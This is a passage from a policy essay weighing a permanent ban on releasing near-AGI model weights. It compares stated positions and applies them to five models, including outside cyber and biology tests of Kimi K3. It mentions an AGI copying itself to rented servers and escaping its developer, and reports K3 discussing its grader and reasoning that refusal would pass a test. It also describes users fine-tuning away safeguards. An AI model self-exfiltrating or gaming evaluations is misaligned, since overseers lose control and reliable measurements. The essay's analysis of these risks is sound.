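Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, also takes a conditional position. He wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that publishing weights was plausibly still doing more good than harm for safety, and that people should weigh the pros and cons again as models approach human level. He wanted democratic governments, not chief executives, to draw the line. By April 2026 he sounded more worried, warning that open models could ultimately be more dangerous than Claude Mythos, a hosted Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws (Nolan,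 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*).

The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if nobody published them. But its author worries more about AI systems taking over, and thinks open weights can reduce that risk by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI. Those benefits count against a permanent ban even if the estimate is right.

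MIRI would intervene earlier, at the training stage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and would monitor runs above 10^22. It has fifteen articles, and none of those described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) deals with publishing weights. The treaty hardly needs such an article for near-AGI models, because it is meant to stop anyone from training them.

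Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar line in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, advises against smaller steps that leave AI research running. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Scher and colleagues also list Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, among those who would prevent superintelligence "before we are ready". All of these proposals have an end point, and they restrict the development of AI rather than the publication of weights.

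In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he knew of no safety organisation that had made opposing open weights central to its activism. A few had proposed policies that would rule out open weights, but only as a side effect.

### The argument for a permanent ban

Put together, these writers' reasons make a stronger case than any of them makes alone:

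1. A near-AGI model would let a small group cause mass harm, or could itself act beyond anyone's control.
2. Nobody can keep safeguards on published weights.
3. Nobody can undo a release.
4. Defences will not keep pace with what the model makes possible.
5. Hosted or vetted access can provide most of the benefits.

Hardly anyone disputes that releasing weights is irreversible. Nobody can recall stolen weights either, so the same argument requires developers to prevent theft, a point that advocates of a ban sometimes leave out. Bengio wants very strong cyber and physical security as AGI approaches, and doesn't think the leading laboratories have a strong security culture.

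### Mass harm and loss of control

The worry about misuse is that even a very small number of people who want a catastrophe could cause one. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) points out that some people might like to see humanity disappear, and that they could give a powerful enough model that goal just by instructing it.

Alexander doubts that the worst attacks would come without warning. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero. He argues that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that the first few deaths will frighten governments into a ban. He admits that attempts may be so rare, and progress so fast, that nobody attempts an attack between those two stages.

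That exception is plausible. Suppose AI-assisted attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and models take two years to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt during those two years is e^−1, or about 37%. The warning also has to come before a developer publishes the more dangerous model.

Loss of control is a different problem. According to AI Frontiers, an AGI could open cryptocurrency wallets, send payments and rent servers to run copies of itself without human oversight. But a model that can do this might also escape from its developer's servers, so the danger is at least as good a reason not to build it as to keep its weights private. Publishing the weights makes the danger worse because nobody can shut down every downloaded copy.

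Astral Codex Ten also replies that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones, so if the closed models were safe, they would have six months to warn people and help them prepare. But Alexander himself says that nobody currently knows how to make such models safe.

### Whether safeguards can survive publication

There is good evidence that users can remove an open model's refusals. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models from which users have deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it, and the paper notes that standard evaluations often miss the change.

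Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data is more promising, because an attacker then has to teach the model a new ability instead of restoring a suppressed one. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, while earlier defences had failed much sooner. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

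This is a real advance, but the attack used little compute. By the rule of thumb for training compute, it took about 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about nine hours. We can therefore learn a good deal from the experiment about amateurs, but much less about the well-funded attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. The attack used about 1/800 of the compute at which MIRI's treaty would begin monitoring, so limits on training can't replace withholding the weights once a dangerous model exists. Bengio makes the same point about controls on chips.

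Modular training, which Amodei favours, is meant to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model so that the developer can remove it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let text about biology change only a reserved set of weights, then disabled those weights. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a common method that trains a finished model to forget. The new method also worked better than filtering when some of the text was mislabelled, which is useful because nobody can label a whole training set perfectly. However, the model was tiny by current standards and was trained on Wikipedia, and the knowledge may still be easy to restore even if it takes seven times as many steps.

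Both methods depend on dangerous knowledge being separable from the rest. That is plausible for some facts about pathogens, but much less so for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill, or for the planning that would let a model evade control. A near-AGI model could also read scientific papers while it runs and work out much of what its developer had filtered out, so these safeguards may be weakest for the models that a permanent ban would cover.

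Özcan and colleagues think it is "far too early to dismiss" technical safeguards, although critics have found that these safeguards weaken useful abilities or fail. The premise that safeguards fail once weights are public is mostly right as of 2026, but there is little evidence that it will be true of every future method.

### Whether wide access helps defenders

In November 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Benzinga's *Let's open source nuclear weapons too* reports that Hinton mockingly proposed in reply to open-source nuclear weapons too, "to make them safer". The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig makes the same comparison in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, although he thinks current models are unlikely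 to pose a significant risk.

The comparison with nuclear weapons assumes that making powerful models public would do more harm than good, which is what the two sides dispute. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a model can also help repair things, such as a software flaw it has found. LeCun's strongest argument is that well-meaning people outnumber malicious ones, so if everyone has a powerful model, the good uses will outweigh the harmful ones.

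Bengio doubts that well-intentioned AGI owners could stop an attacker by outnumbering them. An owner's good intentions don't guarantee that an AGI will behave well, and outnumbering an attacker helps less when the attacker can choose a weapon that favours striking first. For example, someone can develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, while defenders start looking for a cure only afterwards. Amodei's contrast between fixing software and developing vaccines supports the same conclusion.

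Seger and colleagues accept that openness has favoured defenders in ordinary software, but expect highly capable models to be different. Finding and fixing a flaw in a model is slow, the fix is often not straightforward, and people running old copies may never install it, particularly attackers, who have good reason not to.

Bengio also asks whether it would be wise to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and expects readers to say no. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yoshua Bengio* objected that the US National Institutes of Health already publishes the smallpox genome, and argued that sharing such sequences does good. Another commenter thought publishing them was a dangerous mistake. The objection shows that the answer isn't obvious, but a genome is useful only to someone with laboratory skills, and a near-AGI model might supply some of those skills as well as the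 information.

Restricting access to a model can leave defenders without it, as happened with Claude Mythos. Anthropic first shared the model with a small group of American technology firms. Nolan reports that the Bank of England pressed for access on behalf of British banks, while European regulators and executives complained that they couldn't yet judge how exposed they were. Publishing the weights would have helped all of them, but it would also have given attackers the model on the same day. Wider hosted access would help more defenders while preserving their head start over attackers, so the episode is better evidence for that than for open weights.

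### What hosted or vetted access can replace

A ban would hinder some kinds of safety research more than others. Seger and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Researchers who test a model's behaviour can often do so through a programming interface. Those who study how to align a model usually need to fine-tune it, which an interface can allow, though some complain that developers reveal too little about the underlying model. Those who study how a model works internally need full or nearly full access to it. In 2023 Seger and colleagues didn't think this last group lost much without that access, because its methods didn't yet work on the largest models, but that reason weakens as the methods improve.

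For people outside research, they suggest plugins that connect a hosted model to other services, and downloads for customers whose identity and plans the developer has checked. Each copy could carry a unique fingerprint so the developer could trace a leak. Bengio would let trusted researchers access the code, with technical barriers against taking it away.

Vetted access requires someone to choose who gets it. Seger and colleagues expect developers to prefer researchers who support their market interests, and warn that a developer can steer nominally independent work by deciding which permissions to grant. They propose having a body that represents several interests handle requests. Even with such a body, someone else could later change or withdraw the model a vetted user depends on.

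The claim that other forms of access can provide most of the benefits of public weights is therefore fairly convincing for safety testing and commercial products. It is weakest for people who want the weights so they can be independent of the developer.

### Whether a ban would concentrate power

The main objection to this argument concerns people's independence from the organisations that control AI. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing of models would probably fail or backfire, and would concentrate power in the organisations that kept full access. LeCun has said that "the future has to be open source", and Zuckerberg has made a related case in his essays for putting AI in everyone's hands. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, thinks they could determine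 whether people enter as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs" into a future dominated by AI.

This objection is stronger against a permanent ban, which would let a few companies and the governments that supervise them keep exclusive control of near-AGI models permanently. A temporary ban would only give those companies a lead.

Advocates of restriction reply that publishing weights spreads power less than it seems to. Seger and colleagues divide the "democratisation" of AI into four parts: development, use, profits and governance. Publishing weights helps most with development, but even then few organisations can afford the computing power to train a leading model. A company can also gain control by publishing, because it can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Publishing weights helps least with governance, because the public still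 has no say in what the company builds next.

They would spread power through institutions instead. Citizens' assemblies could advise on major decisions, and the public could help choose a company's oversight board. They also suggest giving a "golden share", a nominal share that can outvote all the others, to a trust governed by a representative sample of the public. Bengio also wants outside interests represented in the governance of AI companies. He warned in 2025 that a few companies and a couple of countries could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else.

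The reply is convincing about who trains the most powerful models but less so about who can use them. A downloaded copy protects its holder now, while most of these institutions would have to be built first and could be captured later. A company could also adopt the ban and ignore the institutions.

An international ban would move the power to governments. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, an executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. As a last resort, signatories could attack facilities developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the current course creates more.

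### From "not yet" to "never"

Publishing weights can't be undone, which is a good reason to delay it but not to rule it out forever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model would bring 10 units of benefit and carry a 5% chance of a disaster causing 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 50, so the developer should withhold the weights. If better defences later cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected harm falls to 5 and the developer should publish. An advocate of "never" would have to show that the chance will always stay above 1%, the point in this example where expected harm equals the benefit.

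The argument supports "never" rather than "not yet" only if its premise about defences means that they will never catch up. Safeguards must also keep failing, because a safeguard that survived any fine-tuning could make publication safe by itself. The claim about defences is a strong one, because published weights stay the same while defences can improve. A near-AGI model from 2030 might be useless against the security tools and vaccines of 2050. Seger and colleagues declined to say "never" for this reason.

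An advocate could answer that some attacks will always beat the available defences. Bengio's mutating pathogen is the most plausible example. Cheaper computing might also let attackers retrain old weights into a much more capable model. Both answers may be right, but they apply to particular dangers, so they would justify permanently withholding a model that gives substantial help with such an attack, whether or not it is near-AGI.

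A rule that developers must always withhold the most capable models of the day would be permanent in another sense. The rule would never lapse, but each model could eventually become public as better ones replaced it.

### A line without a test

No agreed test for near-AGI exists, which is a bigger problem for a permanent ban than for a temporary one. Seger and colleagues define highly capable models as those that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. That definition was enough for a paper urging case-by-case assessment, but two developers could apply it to the same model and disagree. A developer that wanted to publish its weights could claim that its model was not yet near-AGI.

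Breadth of ability is also an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. A narrow model that excels at designing pathogens could be too dangerous to publish even if it is far from AGI, and a model that matches most office workers might be poor at everything an attacker needs.

The result can also change after publication. Suppose the test covers 100 occupations, and a model counts as near-AGI if it matches skilled people in 80 of them. A developer finds that its model matches them in 70 and publishes the weights. A year later, with better tools and some fine-tuning, users raise the same model's score to 85. The developer followed the rule, yet the weights of a near-AGI model are now public. A safety margin would help, but nobody knows how much users will be able to improve a model.

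Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by proposing a limit on training compute, which inspectors can estimate without deciding what counts as AGI. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous abilities, so they set the limit low. It would have prohibited training OpenAI's gpt-oss, which used about 5 × 10^24 operations. Like any compute threshold, the limit would need to fall as training methods improve.

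## The same models judged by each position

MIRI's proposed limit would have stopped OpenAI from training gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI tested and then released with open weights. Most disagreements about open weights are harder to see, because the people who disagree are seldom talking about the same model. This section therefore applies every position to the same five models. Gpt-oss-120b, Muse Spark and Kimi K3 are real. The other two are hypothetical open-weight models, one with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview and one near AGI.

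OpenAI and Meta published tests of their own models. For Kimi K3, the most useful evidence comes from outsiders.

### What outside testers found in Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time. Moonshot offered it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

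They used two main tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far a model progresses from triggering a flaw to running arbitrary code on the target. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The average ExploitBench score for the leading American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

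| Test | GLM-5.2 (best open model in June 2026) | Kimi K3 | Leading American hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten runs, while the two best hosted models finished it in six and seven. With only ten runs, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45% (95% confidence interval). UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once given a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show how reliably K3 could attack real companies, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out.

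The gap between K3 and the American models is wide, but it might be narrower for a criminal, because UK AISI / CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

K3 also solved one of the long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, on which Muse Spark had scored zero. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it was the first open-weight model to do so in the company's tests. Among publicly evaluated models, hosted ones first did this in early 2026, so the open models were about half a year behind. K3 solved none of the challenges in Irregular's harder suite, which requires finding new flaws in real targets.

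The broadest comparison in biology comes from a competitor, Reflection, which develops open models and signed the July letter. It tested K3 alongside its own model, Beam, and eleven other open-weight models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), K3 scored highest of the 13 on molecular biology, with 59.3% against 33% for human experts, and on advanced research problems, with 47.9% against 14%. On practical virology questions, K3 scored 50.5% and experts scored 21.1%, but GLM-5.2 had already reached 56.4%, and Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6 also scored 50.5%.

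LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* puts K3 close to Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of its tests of drug research and biological data analysis. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so K3 was about five months behind on these tasks. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), K3 scored 88.9% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. The much older GPT-4o scored 85.0%, so the test is of little use for assessing newer models.

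All of these scores are for K3 as released. Hostile fine-tuning might raise them, and none of them measures whether a beginner would get further in a laboratory with K3 than without it.

The audit is more informative about which safeguards are lost when someone downloads the weights. Agarwal compared K3 on Moonshot's service with the same weights at another host that had no filter. Moonshot's filter left 93.1% of the harmless questions from the biology test unanswered. In a separate test, the weights alone refused 86.5% of unsafe requests and only 4.0% of harmless ones. That is a decent record, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The result may also make K3 look safer than it is. LatchBio found K3 writing about the test or its grader in about 61% of its runs, sometimes when there was no grader, and in one run K3 reasoned that refusing was probably the way to pass.

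### A downloadable model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview

AISI says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to carry out one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Mythos Preview, which AISI had tested earlier, was presumably the first.

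How soon people could download something similar depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests and because a model may stall from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

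Adding four to seven months to April 2026 gives a date between August and November. AISI warns against doing this because the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. K3 is a reason to take the warning seriously. It came out three months after Mythos Preview and produced no full exploits, though it was clearly better than GLM-5.2.

An open copy would probably do more damage than a hosted one of equal ability. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express this with a multiplier:

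expected harm with open weights = s × expected harm with a public programming interface

With open weights, s can exceed 1, because people can copy the weights, strip the safeguards and build the model into automatic attack tools. In an invented example, if a hosted model adds $400 million of expected damage a year and s is 3, the open version adds $1.2 billion. A government with a limit of $1 billion would allow the hosted version and stop the open one, although both have the same abilities. Nobody has measured s. Anterola and colleagues treat their values as illustrations and say that the evidence about forms of release is the weakest part of their model.

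Price also matters because an attacker can keep trying. AISI estimated that a full-length run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### The verdicts

"Publish" below means that a position permits publication, even if it doesn't recommend it. "Test first" means that the verdict depends on a test that the developer hasn't yet run or that somebody else has to run. An (s) marks a verdict that the position's holder has stated, either about the model or about a class that plainly includes it. An (i) marks a verdict inferred from the holder's rules, applied as if they covered every developer. The inferences are based on each real model as it was at release. They assume that the two imaginary models have no safeguards except refusals, and that no open-weight model is as capable.

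| Position | gpt-oss-120b | Muse Spark | Kimi K3 | Mythos-level cyber model | Near-AGI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-risk scholars | Publish (i) | Publish (i) | Publish (i) | No stated answer | No stated answer |
| Meta, 2025 framework | Publish (i) | Publish (i) | Publish (i) | Withhold (i) | Withhold (i) |
| Meta, 2026 framework | Test first (i) | Withhold (s) | Withhold (i) | Withhold (i) | Withhold (i) |
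| OpenAI | Publish (s) | Withhold (i) | Withhold (i) | Withhold (i) | Withhold (i) |
| Google | Publish (i) | No stated answer | No stated answer | No stated answer | Withhold (i) |
| Z.AI and Concordia AI | Publish (i) | Test first (i) | Test first (i) | Withhold (i) | Withhold (i) |
| Anthropic | Publish (i) | Test first (i) | Test first (i) | Test first (s) | Test first (s) |
| Signatories of the July letter | Publish (i) | Publish (i) | Publish (i) | No stated answer | No stated answer |
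| NTIA, 2024 | Publish (i) | Publish (i) | Publish (i) | Test first (i) | Test first (i) |
| EU AI Act | Publish (i) | Test first (i) | Test first (i) | Test first (i) | Test first (i) |
| China's draft controls | Publish (i) | Publish (i) | Publish (i) | No stated answer | No stated answer |
| Tiered release | Test first (i) | Test first (i) | Test first (i) | Withhold (i) | Withhold (i) |
| Temporary withholding (Seger and colleagues) | Publish (i) | Test first (i) | Test first (i) | Withhold (i) | Withhold (i) |
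| Permanent ban on near-AGI weights | No stated answer | No stated answer | No stated answer | No stated answer | Withhold (s) |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Withhold (i) | Withhold (i) | Withhold (i) | Withhold (i) | Withhold (i) |

Only five of the 75 verdicts are stated. Someone who reads the same rules differently could reasonably reach different verdicts on many of the other 70, especially in the columns for Muse Spark and K3.

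### gpt-oss-120b: agreement on the model, not on the judge

Eleven of the fifteen positions would allow OpenAI to publish gpt-oss-120b. The model was no more capable than hosted models that OpenAI had rated below High, other open models came close to it in biology, and OpenAI had tested it after fine-tuning it as an attacker might.

The advocates of tiered release object that OpenAI judged its own models. Özcan and colleagues say that OpenAI's approach "may seem sensible" but is tied to the company's own framework and lacks outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. These objections would hold even if all of OpenAI's results were correct. Meta's 2026 framework also calls for more testing. Meta would have to run its own tests on a fine-tuned copy, and OpenAI's results don't show how the model would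 perform on those tests.

MIRI's verdict doesn't depend on any of this evidence. "Withhold" is shorthand in that row, because the model would not exist under the draft treaty.

### Muse Spark and Kimi K3: the same verdicts, opposite outcomes

Muse Spark and Kimi K3 get the same verdict under every position, yet Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights and Moonshot published K3's on Hugging Face. The verdicts match because the models appear to be similarly capable. K3 scored about five points higher than Muse Spark in molecular biology and one point higher in virology, on what appear to be versions of the same tests, and it seems to be at least as good at long cyberattacks. An outsider who knew only the published rules and scores could not have predicted which model's weights would be released.

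The positions differ on these models mainly because they use different baselines. Compared with the open models of July 2026, K3 added nothing measurable in virology, so the marginal-risk scholars, who put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, would let Moonshot publish the weights. OpenAI's biology baseline is fixed at 2021. By that measure, K3 probably belongs with the OpenAI models rated High, so its weights would need safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Meta has used both kinds of baseline, so its two frameworks reach different conclusions about the same model.

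Two American developers have since applied a threshold that moves with existing open models to their own releases. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that outside testers found no abilities in its Inkling models that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow. The company also fine-tuned variants adversarially because it doesn't consider refusals a durable safeguard.

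Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, meaning that the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Beam had scored 61% on a test about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models and 30 points above the experts' reference score. But GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, so Beam fits the definition of "Limited". K3 was also in the comparison, and the next developer will presumably include Beam in its own. This is a real example of the drifting baseline, which was illustrated earlier with invented numbers.

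K3 is harder to judge on cybersecurity. It completed a simulated network attack in one of ten tries, which would match one of Meta's 2026 examples of a high-risk result if the simulation had penalised K3 for setting off alarms. A test with that penalty could show whether K3 matches the example.

K3 falls under the EU's rules if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which is the only test. By the rule of thumb for training compute, K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, since 10^25 / (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^13. Reflection trained Beam, a much smaller model, on 23.8 trillion tokens, so K3 is very likely above the threshold. Its developer would then have to evaluate it and reduce the risks before putting it on the European market. China's draft would also have covered K3, but the model would probably have received a licence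 automatically.

Meta's "withhold" decision applies to the April 2026 version of Muse Spark. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, but outsiders can't tell whether that contradicted the earlier decision without the results of Meta's release tests.

### The cyber model: nobody says publish

No position clearly allows a developer to publish the imaginary cyber model. Seven call for withholding it, and three call for testing it first. The other five don't settle the question, including those held by the two groups most often associated with open release, the marginal-risk scholars and the signatories of the July letter.

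The scholars' low estimate of cyber risk in 2024 assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, but publishing the weights would give attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day. That weakens the argument, which either group could make, that defenders need such a model too. The model's marginal risk would also be far from zero if the gap between 28.5 steps and 17 roughly reflects its lead over existing open models. Neither group has said how large a lead would be too large.

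Anthropic's answer is incomplete in a different way, because it wants tests but does not define what counts as passing them. Anterola and colleagues found that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy contains no cyber threshold. An earlier version said the right threshold was not yet clear, and the company then dropped the category.

The NTIA's approach fits this case better than any other, because a hosted model had the dangerous ability first. Under that approach, officials should have treated Mythos Preview as a warning in April 2026 and used the following months to choose a response. AISI's estimate suggests they had four to seven months, if the lag held.

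Several of these verdicts could change once a developer released such a model, because Meta's 2025 framework and part of Google's depend on what rivals have already released. OpenAI's exception would help less, because it requires better safeguards than the rival's and the hypothetical model's only safeguard is refusing requests. Z.AI and Concordia AI's "red" classification would not change.

### The near-AGI model: one verdict for several reasons

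Nine positions would withhold the near-AGI model, which seems to be the broadest agreement on withholding any model. But their rules differ and would lead to different decisions as soon as circumstances changed.

If somebody invented a safeguard in 2035 that no amount of fine-tuning could remove, and independent teams confirmed it, OpenAI and Meta's present rules would allow them to publish a protected model's weights. A developer that followed Seger and colleagues could also publish, if the model's other threats were under control. A permanent ban would still forbid publication. Under MIRI's treaty, permission would depend on whether the signatories had agreed that anyone could safely build superintelligence, and a safeguard against misuse wouldn't settle that question.

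The marginal-risk scholars set aside the possibility that an AI system takes over, which is the danger that most concerns advocates of a ban. The July letter doesn't discuss AGI-level models.

### "Open source" and "open weights"

Some disagreements in this debate are about words, and replacing a word with its definition is a quick way to find out which. For example, two people might disagree about whether gpt-oss-120b is open source. One says yes, because anyone may download, change and share it under the Apache 2.0 licence. The other says no, because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data only in outline, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. If they instead ask whether the weights are public and whether the training data is public, they agree that the weights are and the training data isn't, which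 settles the disagreement.

LatchBio calls K3 open-source and the two governments' testers call it open-weight, but they mean the same downloadable model. Similarly, when Zuckerberg says that Meta must be careful about what it open-sources, replacing "open-sources" with "publishes the weights of" doesn't change his argument.

The difference still matters in law because the EU's exemption depends on the licence, so there is good reason to use the right term in a contract or statute. But the difference doesn't affect whether a model is safe to publish.

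### "High" at Meta and at OpenAI

Meta and OpenAI both call some models high-risk or High, but they seem to draw opposite conclusions. Meta's 2025 framework marks high-risk models "Do not release", while OpenAI sells access to models it rates High.

Most of the contradiction arises because the two companies apply the label at different stages. Meta rates a model again after adding safeguards, which is how Muse Spark went from high to moderate. OpenAI's High rating describes what a model can do, so safeguards don't change it. OpenAI would probably have rated Muse Spark High and hosted it anyway, so the companies agree about hosting that model despite their different labels.

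However, OpenAI's High and Meta's high don't describe quite the same ability. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High begins with a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Under Meta's 2025 framework, high was for a model that helped significantly with an attack but couldn't complete it. A model that could carry out a whole attack on a well-protected network was past high and might be critical. In biology the definitions are closer, since both cover help for unskilled people who want known weapons. But Meta's outcomes also include help for experts, most of which OpenAI leaves to its Critical level.

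Anterola and colleagues describe a similar mismatch between OpenAI and Google. They think the two companies' cyber thresholds refer to roughly the same harm, but OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google's depends on the extra damage compared with a world without generative AI. The same model can therefore meet one threshold but not the other.

When each position is applied to the same models, the remaining disagreement is about baselines, and it concerns open weights more than hosted models. The disagreement was larger in 2025. Meta's 2026 framework leads to the same verdict as OpenAI's on four of the five models and calls for a test on the fifth.

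### "Ban" and "mandatory testing"

Amodei denies that Anthropic's call for mandatory tests is a call for a ban. There is some support for the suspicion that it is. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, though "restrict" could mean either requiring tests or imposing a ban.

A ban forbids anyone to publish or use any model of a certain kind, whatever a test would show. Mandatory testing forbids publishing a capable model before it is tested and lets the government stop models that fail. A ban on open weights would stop gpt-oss-120b, but a test probably wouldn't. The cyber model's weights would at present stay private under either rule, because its refusals wouldn't survive and it would therefore fail the test.

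Two governments gave K3 something like a pre-release test and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to hack. Moonshot published the weights four days after they reported this. The governments had no power to stop Moonshot, a Chinese company, and had not set a standard that K3 had to pass. This kind of test informs defenders but doesn't restrict developers, so people who use "mandatory testing" to mean only this aren't asking for any kind of ban.

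Substituting the definitions therefore settles the argument about harmless models. For models like K3, it shifts the argument from motives to the more useful question of where the pass mark should be.

### "For now" and "not until"

The NTIA declined to restrict weights "at this time". Seger and colleagues would withhold the weights of dangerous models "at least initially", and Özcan and colleagues would wait for credible evidence that someone can manage the risks. All three expect to revise their answer when they know more, but they disagree about what to do until then.

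"For now" and "not until" set different rules. Under "for now", developers may publish a model until there is strong evidence that it is dangerous. Under "not until", they may not publish a model that could be dangerous until there is strong evidence that it is safe. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence clearly points one way, but when it is inconclusive, only the first allows the developer to publish.

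The evidence is usually inconclusive. K3 answers virology questions better than experts do, but nobody has shown whether that helps a beginner grow a virus. This is too little evidence to justify restricting the weights under the NTIA's rule or releasing them under the other rule, so people who agree on every score and definition can still disagree about K3.

The disagreement is about which mistake is worse. A developer that wrongly withholds K3 can publish it a year later, after researchers and small firms have lost a year's use of it, but it can't take K3 back once the weights are public. That favours "not until", provided evidence of safety eventually arrives. For harms as rare as an engineered pandemic, it may never arrive, and "not until" would then keep the weights private for as long as the rule lasted.
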